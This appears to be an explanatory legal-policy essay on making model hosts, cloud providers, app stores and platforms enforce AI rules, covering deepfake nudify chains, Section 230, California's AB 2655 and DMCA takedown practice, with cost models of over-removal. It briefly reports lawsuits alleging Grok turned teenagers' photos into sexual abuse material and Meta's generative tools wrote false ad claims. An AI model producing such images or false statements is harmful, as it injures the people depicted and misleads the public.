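# Making private intermediaries enforce AI rules, and the problem of over-removal

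## Private intermediaries, AI misuse and the three ways enforcement can fail

An intermediary is a company that carries, hosts, sells or pays for something that other people made. In AI, the term covers websites where people download models, cloud companies that rent out computing power, app stores, and social platforms where people post AI output. To stop AI misuse, governments increasingly put duties on these companies and penalise those that fail to meet them. Deputizing means using law or pressure to make an intermediary enforce a rule against its own users or customers. The practice is older than AI. American copyright law has worked partly this way since 1998, and banks have had to check on their customers for decades.

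The objections are old too. A deputized company may delete lawful material as a precaution, or leave unlawful material up. It may also end up with rules that suit its own business.

### One set of pictures, four companies

Suppose a man wants fake nude pictures of a former classmate. He starts with an open image model, one whose developer has published its weights. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. He trains the model further on photographs from her social media account. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how such tools spread, reports that DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, can do this with three to five pictures. This produces a fine-tuned variant, often a small add-on file called a LoRA. He uploads it to a model host, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai where people download models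 that others made. Then he rents a cloud server to run it and sells access through an app. The app soon accepts any photograph a customer uploads, making it a nudify app, which turns ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude or sexual images. He posts some of the pictures of his classmate on a social platform.

Nobody can tell from a model's weights whose face it will draw, so the model host's staff would have to run the model or rely on the name, description and sample pictures that the man attached. They can delete the file, close his account and refuse the same file if someone uploads it again, but they cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

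The cloud provider sees an account, a payment card and some hours of use on a graphics processor. It does not ordinarily look inside the machines it rents out, and from outside, this job looks like any other image generation. It can suspend the account or turn the customer away. A government can also require customer verification, which means the provider must establish who a customer is before or while serving them. The man can avoid all of this if he has some technical skill and a good enough computer, because he can then download a model and run it at home.

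An app store reviews an app's screenshots, description and code. If the man calls his product a photo editor, the reviewer has to notice what kind of editing it does. The store can refuse or remove the app, but he could still sell the same service from a website.

Only the social platform sees the picture and its caption, and it may also receive a complaint from the woman herself. The picture still does not show whether she agreed to it. The platform can delete it, suspend the account, block identical copies and report the man to the police. The intermediaries in this chain that can stop the most pictures know the least about them. Deleting the model at the host would stop thousands of pictures that nobody has made yet, on very little evidence of harm, whereas the platform has the evidence but can remove only one copy.

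A government has good reasons to go to these companies first. The person who made the pictures may be anonymous, abroad or fifteen years old, and a court order against them would come months after the pictures appeared. The companies have addresses and lawyers, there are not many of them, and any one of them could act the same day. They also pay for the enforcement, so the legislature doesn't have to fund it.

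Kamachee and colleagues call developers and model hosts the critical bottlenecks of the chain. They took ten families of popular open video models and counted search results for variants that specialise in sexual content. One family, Wan 2.x, made up about 62 per cent of those results on Civitai and a site that archives its models. The count assumes that sexual content in general is a fair proxy for non-consensual sexual content. The bottleneck is real, but models can get past it, because the archive exists to get around Civitai's moderation.

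### What would count as failure

Over-removal is taking down or blocking material that the rule does not forbid. Under-enforcement is leaving up material that the rule forbids, or letting it return. To measure either, somebody independent has to judge a sample of items against the rule and compare the verdicts with what the company did.

How serious over-removal looks depends on the denominator. Suppose a platform receives reports about 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are unlawful. Its reviewers remove 60 of the unlawful pictures and 90 of the 900 lawful ones. Three-fifths of all removals are mistakes, but nine-tenths of the lawful pictures stay up. The platform also leaves up 40 of the 100 unlawful pictures, so it over-removes and under-enforces at the same time, with the same staff and the same rule.

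If a legislature then threatens the platform with fines, its reviewers might delete any picture they are unsure about. Suppose they now catch 80 of the unlawful pictures but also remove 270 lawful ones, which halves under-enforcement and triples over-removal. If 20 of the deleted unlawful pictures return under new accounts, 40 are up again, as many as before the threat, and the lawful pictures stay down. These figures exclude pictures that nobody reported, which a study based on reports will miss.

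Regulatory capture, the shaping of a rule or its enforcement to serve the firms it should bind, cannot be measured as a ratio. One can look for it in a rule by comparing successive drafts with what firms asked for and checking whether the changes lowered their costs or raised their rivals' costs. In enforcement, one can check whether a company treats its large customers more leniently than its small ones for the same offence. A rule that matches what firms requested is weak evidence of capture on its own, because firms sometimes ask for sensible things.

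All of these measures require knowing which rule a deletion was based on, and most datasets don't record this. A platform may delete a picture because a statute requires it or because the company's own terms forbid it, and the terms usually go further. The pictures of the classmate may break both. A photographer's nude portrait of a consenting model may break only the terms, in which case deleting it is not over-removal under the statute. If the platform logs both deletions as "adult content", nobody can tell afterwards what the law caused. Attributing every deletion to the law exaggerates its effect, but counting only the deletions that the company labels as legal understates it, since a company may widen its terms precisely because a statute is coming. A company may also widen its terms after jawboning, which is informal pressure by officials to suppress something without a legal order,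 and it will still log the resulting deletions under its terms.

### Four legal arrangements

The law can put an intermediary in quite different positions, and the same company may be in several at once for different kinds of material.

| Arrangement | When the intermediary is liable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Not for what its users supply, whether it acts or not | Section 230 (US) |
| Liability after knowledge or notice | When it learns of an unlawful item and leaves it up | Digital Millennium Copyright Act (US); Digital Services Act (EU) |
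| Removal deadline with penalties | When a reported item that the law forbids is still up after a fixed time | NetzDG (Germany); TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) |
| Direct ban on offering a tool | When it makes the tool available | Minnesota's ban on nudification technology |

Liability after notice normally comes with a safe harbor, which protects an intermediary as long as it meets set conditions. The usual condition is notice and takedown, which requires the intermediary to act once someone reports an item. The American copyright statute also provides for a counter-notice, a user's formal objection to a removal, which can get the item restored. A removal deadline replaces "promptly" with a fixed number of hours, such as 48 in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent. Notice rules and deadlines both make it riskier to leave an item up but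 do little to change the risk of deleting it. That imbalance causes collateral censorship, in which an intermediary suppresses someone else's lawful speech to protect itself from liability.

A direct ban removes the need to decide what to do about each picture. Minnesota banned nudification technology itself, and Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge refused, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favoured the state. A ban can still restrict lawful things. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though it opposes nudify apps, objects that Minnesota did not tailor the law narrowly. Over-removal in that case would mean companies withdrawing image tools or never offering them, which is harder to count than deleted posts.

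### Section 230 and the question of who made the picture

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service", which includes practically every website, as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This immunity overrides conflicting state and local laws. It does not cover federal criminal law or copyright, and Congress, unlike the states, can add further exceptions. The immunity also protects companies that remove content, because it covers decisions "to edit, to remove, or to post", an appeals court's phrase that X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) relies on. A user whose lawful picture is removed therefore has as little legal recourse against the platform as the victim of an unlawful picture that stays up.

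The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the protection does not cover information a provider has developed itself. The statute counts as a content provider anyone "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. In the classmate's case, the social platform did not make the picture, so a state-law claim against it for hosting the picture would probably fail. The model host has a similar argument, since the man supplied the file. The app's case is harder to decide, because its software composed the picture at a customer's request.

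Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks a company gets no immunity for words its chatbot produces, Reason reports. The legal scholars Jess Miers and Eric Goldman see chatbot output as a hybrid case. That view has some merit, because a prompt can contain nearly everything objectionable in the answer, or almost none of it. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) tie immunity to how engineers built the system. They distinguish programs that only quote existing text from those that compose new sentences, and they argue against both blanket immunity and broad liability.

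On the same day in March 2026, a federal judge ruled in two cases about fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge held Meta immune because its targeting tools were "content neutral on their own", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative tools had written some of the false statements, and the judge refused immunity. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) cites the ruling's distinction that a service may structure what its users provide but may not "create the information itself".

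*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though. The judge was ruling on allegations, without evidence of what the tools wrote. He later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the claims, as Eric Goldman's blog recounts in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

Higher courts have had few chances to decide how far Section 230 immunity protects AI companies, partly because the parties keep arguing about other things. Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not invoked Section 230 in a prominent suit against it when Fortune (2025) looked at the case. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) likewise found that many of the first disputes over conversational AI do not depend on the statute. Three teenagers from Tennessee are suing xAI, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Their case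 could test the limits of the immunity, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026). xAI has meanwhile sued one of its own users in South Carolina for allegedly making such material with Grok. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that xAI did this while facing suits that put the responsibility on xAI.

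Section 230 has become harder to rely on, even where it applies. In *California v. Meta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's decision to deny it Section 230 protection. *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* (Law360) reports that the court read the statute as a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the ruling misguided and warns of long and costly lawsuits for services of every size. For a small model host, the cost of the lawsuit may matter more than the verdict, so even a host that expects to win after two years of litigation has a reason to delete the file now.

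### How immunity stopped California's election-deepfake law

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a parody advertisement in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris calls herself a "diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, and on September 17 he signed Assembly Bill 2655.

The law applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to give residents a way to report "materially deceptive" digital media about candidates, election officials and elected officials, and to answer each report within 36 hours. If a reported item met that definition and was likely to do the kind of harm the law described, such as damage to a candidate's prospects, the platform had to remove it within 72 hours of the report. The duty to remove began 120 days before an election. Outside that window, the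 platform only had to label the item. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could sue for a court order if they disagreed with the platform's decision. The statute set no fines and gave nobody a way to challenge a wrongful removal.

Kohls, X Corp., the video platform Rumble and others sued in *Kohls v. Bonta*. According to X Corp., California's main argument was that the law did not treat platforms as publishers because it left them no editorial choice about the material it covered. Judge John Mendez disagreed on August 5, 2025. He reasoned that removing content is something publishers do, so liability for failing to remove it treats the platform as a publisher, and that labelling resembles editing. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), which he signed on August 20, bars the state from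 enforcing any part of the law against X Corp. and Rumble. California later agreed with the remaining plaintiffs not to enforce it against any service that has Section 230 immunity.

The use of AI to make the videos did not affect the outcome. California conceded that users had supplied the content, so the dispute about machine-made output never arose. If Grok had produced the Harris video on request, California would have found it much harder to concede this.

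Mendez also accepted that the law would lead platforms to "censor too much". He predicted this from the statute's incentives, without a count of removals, but the prediction is plausible. He found that at least 866 people would qualify as candidates in the 2026 elections, and X carries roughly 170 billion posts a year. An analysis for a California Assembly committee had warned that platforms would find it considerably harder to make such judgments at scale than a court does case by case. When the state's lawyers were asked in court whether the Harris parody met the nearly identical definition in a companion law, they would say only that one could argue it either way. A platform would have had 72 hours to decide, and it could have been sued for keeping the video up but not penalized for taking it down.

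California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where X Corp. filed its answering brief in March 2026. A win for the state would not by itself revive the law, because Mendez left X Corp.'s and Rumble's free-speech claims undecided. Nine days after the judgment, Mendez struck down the companion law, AB 2839, on free-speech grounds (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). That law let people sue users who share election deepfakes. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, expects that laws requiring platforms to remove content will fail the same test, since the Supreme Court has come to treat moderation as protected editorial judgment. Mei regrets this and thinks it risks turning the First Amendment into a general veto on governing.

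## Why a host may remove lawful material or leave unlawful material up

Judge Mendez's prediction about California's election-deepfake law rested on an argument that judges and legal scholars had made about booksellers and message boards long before anyone applied it to AI. The argument has several premises, and they don't all hold equally well for a social platform, a model host and a cloud provider.

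### Gatekeepers

The theory began as an argument for making private parties help enforce the law. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who did not commit a wrong but could have stopped it by refusing to cooperate. He called this gatekeeper liability. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A fraudulent company needs its accountant's signature, so an accountant who fears punishment has a reason to check carefully before signing.

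*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeping. First, the misconduct must be serious, and ordinary penalties must fail to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper must lack enough reason of its own to step in. Third, it must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer could turn to other suppliers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get it to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties.

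The man who makes fake nudes of his classmate meets the first condition because he is hard to find. The model host struggles to meet the third, because the man can download the same model from an archive. The cloud provider struggles to meet the fourth, because it does not look inside the machines it rents out. The social platform does better on both, at least for its own copy of the picture, but its reviewers still have to guess whether the woman consented.

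Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on a simple test, from chaperones, who watch over a client through a long and close relationship. Accountants can be chaperones because they know their clients' business. Zittrain doubts that the operator of an online message board can be one, since the operator would have to know everything people post and judge whether it is true. A model host with thousands of uploaders is in much the same position. It could act as a bouncer and refuse every file named after a real person, but it would also turn away an artist who had trained a model on her own face.

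The older theory largely leaves out people like that artist. Laidlaw (2010), in *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers*, objects that it treats the people subject to a gatekeeper's control mainly as sources of misconduct and gives little weight to their rights. The free-speech scholars start from those rights.

### Why a host gives up someone else's speech

In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) defines collateral censorship as the state targeting one party, A, to control the speech of another, B. He credits the legal scholar Michael Meyerson with coining the term in 1995. Balkin sees no special problem when A is a newspaper and B is its reporter or advertiser, because the law can assume that a newspaper has a stake in defending what it prints. That assumption does not hold for a company whose users are millions of strangers.

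Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, explains that people who post have motives the host doesn't share. They may want to build a reputation, get revenge, repay a community that helped them, or just express themselves. The host may earn advertising revenue, but that depends on having many posts and barely changes when one is removed. The host therefore loses almost nothing by deleting a post, however much the post was worth to its author.

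Wu thinks hosts remove too much because they gain even less from speech than speakers do. Courts have already adjusted defamation law so that it doesn't deter speakers too much. If a court applies the same law to a host, the host will drop the speech sooner than the speaker would. Wu rejects the simpler argument that hosts should not be liable for all the harm speech causes because they don't capture its full value. Speakers rarely capture the full value of their speech either, and the law still holds them liable for libel.

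The host also faces more risk than the person posting, because it knows less about whether the post is true. An employee who accuses her company of fraud on a message board may have seen the documents, but the board's moderators have not, and they have many other posts to review. In principle, she could pay the host to take the risk or promise to cover any damages. Wu doubts that this would work often, because bargaining over each post is too expensive, the host may never collect on the promise, and a person willing to risk a lawsuit may have no money to offer.

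Kreimer (2006), in *Censorship by Proxy*, describes hosts as having a "peculiarly fragile commitment" to other people's speech, and observes that dropping a marginal website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer. Sadeghi (2019), in *Election Speech and Collateral Censorship*, gives an offline example in which a billboard company refused to display a nonprofit's campaign advertisement after being threatened with legal action.

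Kreimer adds that intermediaries often lack the tools to block material precisely. Pennsylvania told internet service providers to block about 400 web addresses that officials linked to child sexual abuse material. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*, a federal court found that the providers had also blocked around 1.2 million innocent websites. Only one provider insisted on a court order, and the state's attorney general responded with a press release that in effect accused it of helping paedophiles.

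That is about 3,000 innocent sites for every target, mostly because the cheapest way to block one page also blocked its neighbours. A model host can delete a single file, so the ratio is a poor guide to what it would do. The ratio may be more relevant to cloud providers, because a provider that cannot tell which job on a customer's account is unlawful may have to suspend the whole account.

### From a bookshop to America Online

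In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for selling obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. As Wu recounts, the Court expected that booksellers under such a rule would stock only books they had time to inspect and would be too timid to sell some legal ones. The Court wrote that the public would then bear the booksellers' burden.

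*Smith* protects a bookseller who does not know what a book contains. It is much less clear whether *Smith* protects one who has received a complaint. Courts decided so few such cases that the question was still open when the internet made it urgent.

Two early rulings gave online companies a reason not to screen content. In 1991, a court excused CompuServe from liability for a newsletter in its online library because the court believed the company could not screen what people uploaded, a belief Zittrain says was mistaken. In 1995, another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because the company screened its message boards and advertised itself as a family service. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly to undo the Prodigy ruling.

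In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the plaintiff argued that, despite Section 230, the company was liable for defamatory messages once he had told it about them, as a bookseller would be. The federal appeals court rejected this argument, writing that a company facing such liability would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not they were defamatory. Anyone who disliked a post could then get it removed by complaining.

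*Zeran* therefore extends the reasoning of *Smith* from hosts that know nothing to hosts that know about a complaint. This extension depends on the factual claim that hosts will not check whether complaints are true. Kreimer gives the example of Diebold, a voting machine maker that used baseless copyright claims to get embarrassing internal documents off the web. Of the dozens of providers that received the demand, most gave in and only one refused. One episode cannot show how often providers give in to baseless complaints.

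### The decision in numbers

The argument is easier to test when written as arithmetic. Suppose a host has received a complaint about a picture, and the chance that the picture is unlawful is q. The host gains b from keeping the picture up. If the picture is unlawful and stays up, the host has a chance e of being punished, with a penalty of L. If the host removes a lawful picture, it loses w, perhaps because the user complains or leaves.

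If the host keeps the picture, it gains b and expects to pay q × e × L. If it removes the picture, it expects to lose (1 − q) × w. Keeping is at least as good as removing when

b − qeL ≥ −(1 − q)w

which rearranges to

q ≤ (b + w) / (eL + w)

The right-hand side is the host's threshold. If the picture is more likely than that to be unlawful, it comes down.

Let L be $53,088, the maximum civil penalty for one violation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule, and let e be 1 per cent. The expected penalty for keeping a picture that is certainly unlawful is then about $531. The other two figures are invented, and they greatly affect the result.

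| Gain from keeping (b) | Cost of a wrongful removal (w) | The host removes the picture if the chance that it is unlawful exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | about 0.2% |
| $1 | $100 | about 16% |
| $1,000 | $0 | It never removes it |

In the first case, a host might have 1,000 pictures, each with a 1 per cent chance of being unlawful. It would earn $1,000 by keeping them all, but would expect to pay about $5,300 in penalties for the ten it expects to be unlawful. It therefore deletes all 1,000, about 990 of which are lawful, even if its managers dislike none of them. Banks respond to a similar imbalance when they report customers they barely suspect.

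In the second case, a wrongful removal costs the host $100, so the same 1,000 pictures stay up, including the ten unlawful ones. Anything that raises w protects some unlawful material as well as lawful material.

In the third case, a popular model might bring its host $1,000 in subscriptions. Even if the managers are certain the model is unlawful, they expect to pay $531 if they leave it up, and so come out $469 ahead. Writers on collateral censorship mostly discuss hosts that gain too little from an item to defend it. A host that gains a lot will under-enforce, because it also compares its gain with what it expects to pay.

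The penalty is the same in all three cases, so legislators cannot fix both problems by setting a different single penalty. If they think leaving up one unlawful picture is as bad as deleting ten lawful ones, they would want hosts to remove anything with more than a one-in-eleven (about 9 per cent) chance of being unlawful. If a wrongful removal costs the host nothing, a penalty of about $1,100 would produce that threshold for the $1 picture, but the $1,000 model would need a penalty of $1.1 million. A fine that rises with a company's revenue only partly solves this, because a rich company may still earn very little from any one picture.

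The formula also shows why complaints are so effective under a notice rule. Before anyone complains, e is zero, so the host has no legal reason to remove anything. Even a false complaint raises e. A detailed complaint may also raise q, but a host with a threshold of 0.2 per cent will remove the picture even if the complaint is sloppy.

A host can also try to keep e at zero by avoiding knowledge of what it hosts, for example by making its complaint form hard to find. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses the same problem in corporate finance, where gatekeepers may take a "head-in-the-sand" approach to their clients. A rule that penalizes hosts only for material they know about can therefore lead them to remove lawful material that people report and leave up unlawful material that nobody reports.

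### Why a short deadline discourages checking

So far the host has had to guess. Suppose it can instead pay c for a review that always gives the right answer. It will keep the picture if it is lawful and remove it if not, so it expects to gain (1 − q)b − c. That beats removing the picture blindly only if

(1 − q)(b + w) > c

If b is $1 and w is zero, a review that costs $1 or more is not worth paying for. Keller makes the same point about real companies in *Internet Platforms*. A platform that accepts an accusation at face value avoids paying a lawyer, or "even a minimum-wage employee", to assess it.

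Now let w be $100 and c be $20. Review is better than blind removal if the probability q that the picture is unlawful is below about 80 per cent. It is better than leaving the picture up unreviewed only if q(eL − b) is greater than c, which here means q must be above about 4 per cent. The host's staff will therefore review pictures between those two thresholds. Without looking, they will leave up pictures below the lower one and delete pictures above the higher one.

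A short deadline raises c, the cost of a review. A moderator with three weeks can email the photographer, ask for the model's signed release and wait for a reply, but one with 48 hours may not get an answer in time. The host must also pay people to work nights and weekends, and some complaints will need a lawyer at short notice. Once a review costs more than about $85, no picture in this example is worth reviewing, and the host goes back to guessing, using the 16 per cent threshold.

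The staff used to check every picture between 4 and 80 per cent, keeping the lawful ones and removing the unlawful ones. Now they check none of these, and they delete those above 16 per cent and leave the rest up. A shorter deadline can therefore make both over-removal and under-enforcement worse, even if the penalty has not changed.

Real reviewers also make mistakes, especially in a hurry, which makes a review worth less to the host. Software can lower the cost of only some kinds of checking. Keller explains that filters such as YouTube's Content ID, which reportedly cost $60 million to develop, find copies of material that a person has already flagged, but cannot determine whether new material is unlawful. A filter cannot distinguish a recruiter's use of an Islamic State video from a news programme's, and it cannot detect consent. A small model host could not afford to spend close to $60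 million, even on a filter that only finds copies.

### The case for making hosts pay

Under full immunity, e is zero, so a host that gains a dollar from a picture will keep it up even if everyone involved knows it is unlawful, unless the host has its own reason to remove it. The woman in the picture bears the harm. Rustad and Koenig (2005), in *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, complained that courts had stretched Section 230 until internet providers had no duty to limit ongoing harm. They proposed a limited duty to remove or block the material causing it.

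Economists would ask who could have prevented the harm with the least effort and expense. In the classmate's case that is probably the platform, which can delete its copy in a minute. Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, used this reasoning to question the immunity of internet providers whose networks spread viruses and other malicious code. Lichtman (2004), in a shorter article with the same title, pointed out that the law already holds some people liable for harm that others cause. A bar can be liable when a drunk customer drives off and hurts someone, and a car owner can be liable for a driver who borrowed the car.

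The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost does not have to do everything possible to prevent it. Brookings' *Copyright, the Internet, and Efficient Risk Bearing* quotes Judge Richard Posner's view that the copyright safe harbors require providers to do only what they "can reasonably be asked to do" about repeat infringers. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics can show how to hold platforms accountable without losing the benefits they provide, and that advances in AI make this more urgent.

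Lichtman and Posner also responded to the worry about over-removal, and Kreimer describes their response in order to attack it. They argued that customers will leave a provider that blocks too much, and that a provider can charge risky users more instead of cutting them off. In the example with a $1 gain, a picture with a 1 per cent chance of being unlawful costs the host $5.31 in expected penalties. If the host charged the uploader $4.31, it would break even and could leave the picture up.

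Kreimer doubts that many hosts would charge users a fee to cover the risk of liability. Google doesn't charge searchers or the sites they find, so it has no bill to add a fee to. A company that does charge would have to base the fee on the average risk of a whole class of users. A careful photographer would then pay for the offences of careless ones, and she might leave. If other careful users also left, the average risk and the fee would rise, and the host might eventually drop the whole class. Paying the fee also wouldn't protect the photographer from being sued herself.

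These objections are convincing for free services but weaker for cloud providers, which already bill each customer and could charge more for risky work. Wu reports that the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani drew a related distinction in 2002. Hamdani agreed that internet providers do not capture the full value of what they carry, but he contrasted them with companies such as auction sites, which lose money with each listing they block. A host that sells access to individual models resembles an auction site, so liability might cause less over-removal there than on a free message board.

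Wu thinks the collateral-censorship argument has limits. It gives no reason to protect a company that is really the speaker, and the company behind the nudify app may be one because its software makes the picture. It also doesn't rule out duties that make sense only for an intermediary. For example, Wu would let a customer sue an internet provider that promised to scan the customer's email for viruses and didn't. A duty on cloud providers to verify their customers looks similar, because nobody could impose it on the customers instead. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo sees promise in making firms inspect the businesses they deal with, since regulators are short of resources, but he warns that a badly designed duty leaves the firms with unaccountable authority.

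Wu's second limit is harder to apply to removal deadlines. Only a host can have a duty to take something down within 48 hours of a complaint, so on his account the legislature had the chance to choose a penalty that suits hosts, though it may not have done so. In the first example above, a $53,088 penalty produces a threshold of 0.2 per cent whether or not the uploader also faces a penalty.

American courts have removed some of the liability this argument depends on. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a billion-dollar copyright verdict against Cox Communications, an internet provider that had not cut off customers who repeatedly pirated music and films. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company does not infringe copyright by "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will misuse it, according to Reason's *Unanimous Supreme Court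 Says Internet Service Provider Not Liable* (2026). A company that is not liable gains nothing by meeting the conditions of a safe harbor, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *Decorative Safe Harbors* warns that the ruling may make the copyright safe harbors largely irrelevant.

If that is right, companies like Cox now have less reason to cut off customers, whether innocent or pirates. But the ruling concerns copyright and a company that sells internet access. It settles much less about a host that stores a particular file and has received a complaint about it.

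### Advertisers, users and staff

In the arithmetic, b is a small positive number, but a lawful picture can cost a host money. In 2017, after news reports about extremist videos on YouTube, advertisers threatened to leave. Keller writes that YouTube changed its policies almost overnight and that independent video makers lost much of their income. If a picture drives away $5 of advertising, b is minus $5, and a host that loses nothing by removing the picture will remove it even if it has complete immunity. This is one reason platforms' own terms usually prohibit more than the law does.

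Users can discourage over-removal by leaving. Kreimer accepts that an internet provider that blocked all pornography would lose customers, but he thinks people rarely notice smaller gaps. When he searched Google's images for "sex" in June 2005, he found 1.7 million results without the filter and 1.12 million with the default setting. The default hid about a third of the results, and Google mentioned the filter only on its preferences page. Many people also cannot switch provider easily, because they use the connection at their job or college or would have to give up an email address.

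This probably matters less on a model host, where the person who uploaded a model will notice that it is gone and can tell everyone who used it. For such a host, w may be quite high for a deletion and much lower for a quieter step, such as hiding the model from search results.

Managers and staff also have convictions, which can lead them to remove material or to keep it up. After the white-nationalist march in Charlottesville in 2017, several internet companies refused to do business with neo-Nazi sites, a decision that Balkin attributes to the companies and not to any government. The provider that stood up to Diebold showed the opposite conviction, since dropping the documents would have been cheaper. Giving that provider a large w describes its behaviour but doesn't explain why it cared.

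L can be positive even without a statute. Kreimer counts "the threat of official displeasure" among the things that can outweigh a host's small gain from one customer, so jawboning (informal government pressure) may have the same effect as a fine.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Nobody outside a company can observe b or w, so almost any single decision will fit the formula after the fact. The formula is more useful for predicting what happens when something visible changes.

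The simplest test of this theory is to send hosts groundless complaints about plainly lawful material. The theory predicts that hosts that earn little from the material will usually remove it. If most of them check the complaint and refuse, then either checking costs less than the theory assumes or wrongful removals hurt the host more. Giving users a real chance to object should also keep more lawful material up, as long as the penalty stays the same. If it makes no difference, users may not be objecting, or their objections may not hurt the host.

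After a legislature shortens a deadline, hosts are likely to check fewer complaints and remove more material that is doubtful but lawful. A rise in total removals would not be enough to show this, because the hosts might be removing more unlawful material, as the legislature intended. Small hosts are likely to comply with complaints more readily than large ones because they have fewer lawyers and no expensive filters.

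Hosts are probably more likely to leave unlawful material up when it earns them money. For example, a popular paid model is likely to stay up after complaints more often than an obscure free model on the same host that is just as likely to be unlawful. Deleted files will also probably reappear often where nobody checks for re-uploads.

If advertisers, users and staff values explain most removals, a new penalty should change little about what comes down, and so should its repeal.

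## Audits of real copyright notices under the DMCA

Copyright has produced the longest record of how hosts handle complaints. Since 1998, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) has offered American hosts and search engines a safe harbor if they act on copyright owners' notices. Google has for years sent many of the notices it receives to a public archive. Researchers can use these notices to estimate how often people demand removals they have no right to, but it is harder to find out how often lawful material is then removed.

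### How section 512 works

Suppose a photographer finds her picture on a stranger's blog. She sends the blog's host a notice that identifies the picture and the page and gives her contact details. She states that the notice is accurate and that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She also declares, under penalty of perjury, that she owns the copyright or acts for the owner. The perjury penalty covers only that last declaration, so an owner who mistakes a lawful parody for an infringement does not risk a perjury charge.

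The host must then remove the picture "expeditiously", which the statute does not define as a number of hours. A host that ignores a valid notice loses the safe harbor and has to defend itself under ordinary copyright law, though it is not automatically liable. Damages can reach $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The host does not have to search for infringements, and a federal appeals court has refused to make hosts prevent a deleted file from being uploaded again.

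The host also tells the blogger, who can send a counter-notice. The host forwards it, with the blogger's name and address, to the photographer, who has ten business days to sue. If she doesn't, the host puts the picture back within fourteen business days of receiving the counter-notice. A lawful picture therefore stays down for at least two weeks even if everyone follows the rules. Search engines do not have to tell a website's owner when they remove a link to the site.

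To keep the safe harbor, a company must also close the accounts of "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances", and Congress defined neither phrase. Most companies count each notice as a strike, although a notice is only an accusation.

Section 512(f) lets people sue anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice. Diebold, a voting machine maker, lost such a case in 2004, but courts have more often sided with senders. The best-known case is *Lenz v. Universal*, which began when Universal Music had YouTube take down Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held that a sender must consider fair use, the exception that permits some copying without a licence, before sending a notice. It also held that a sender who sincerely believes the use is not fair has met this duty, even if a court would disagree. A person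 who wins recovers only proven losses, which are likely to be small for a home video.

A host that removes a lawful picture is safer still, because its terms of service usually prevent the user from suing it for this collateral censorship. If a host earns $1 from each picture and has a 1 per cent chance of having to pay $150,000 for each infringing picture it keeps, it will delete any picture with more than a 0.07 per cent chance of infringing.

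### What companies said about their own practice

Real companies vary more than this. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) combined two audits of notices with surveys and interviews of 29 online companies, about half of them with fewer than 100 employees, and six large senders of notices.

Most of the 29 companies still had people read the notices. Nine had received fewer than 100 notices in 2013. Another group received tens of thousands or millions a year, mostly from software that searches the web for copies, and had largely given up human review. Some companies had gone beyond what the statute requires by filtering uploads, letting trusted copyright owners delete material directly, or signing private agreements with them.

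Most companies said they removed material when they were unsure, and four had complied with every notice. One described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Another asked the sender to withdraw a notice when the use looked like fair use, but deleted the item if the sender refused.

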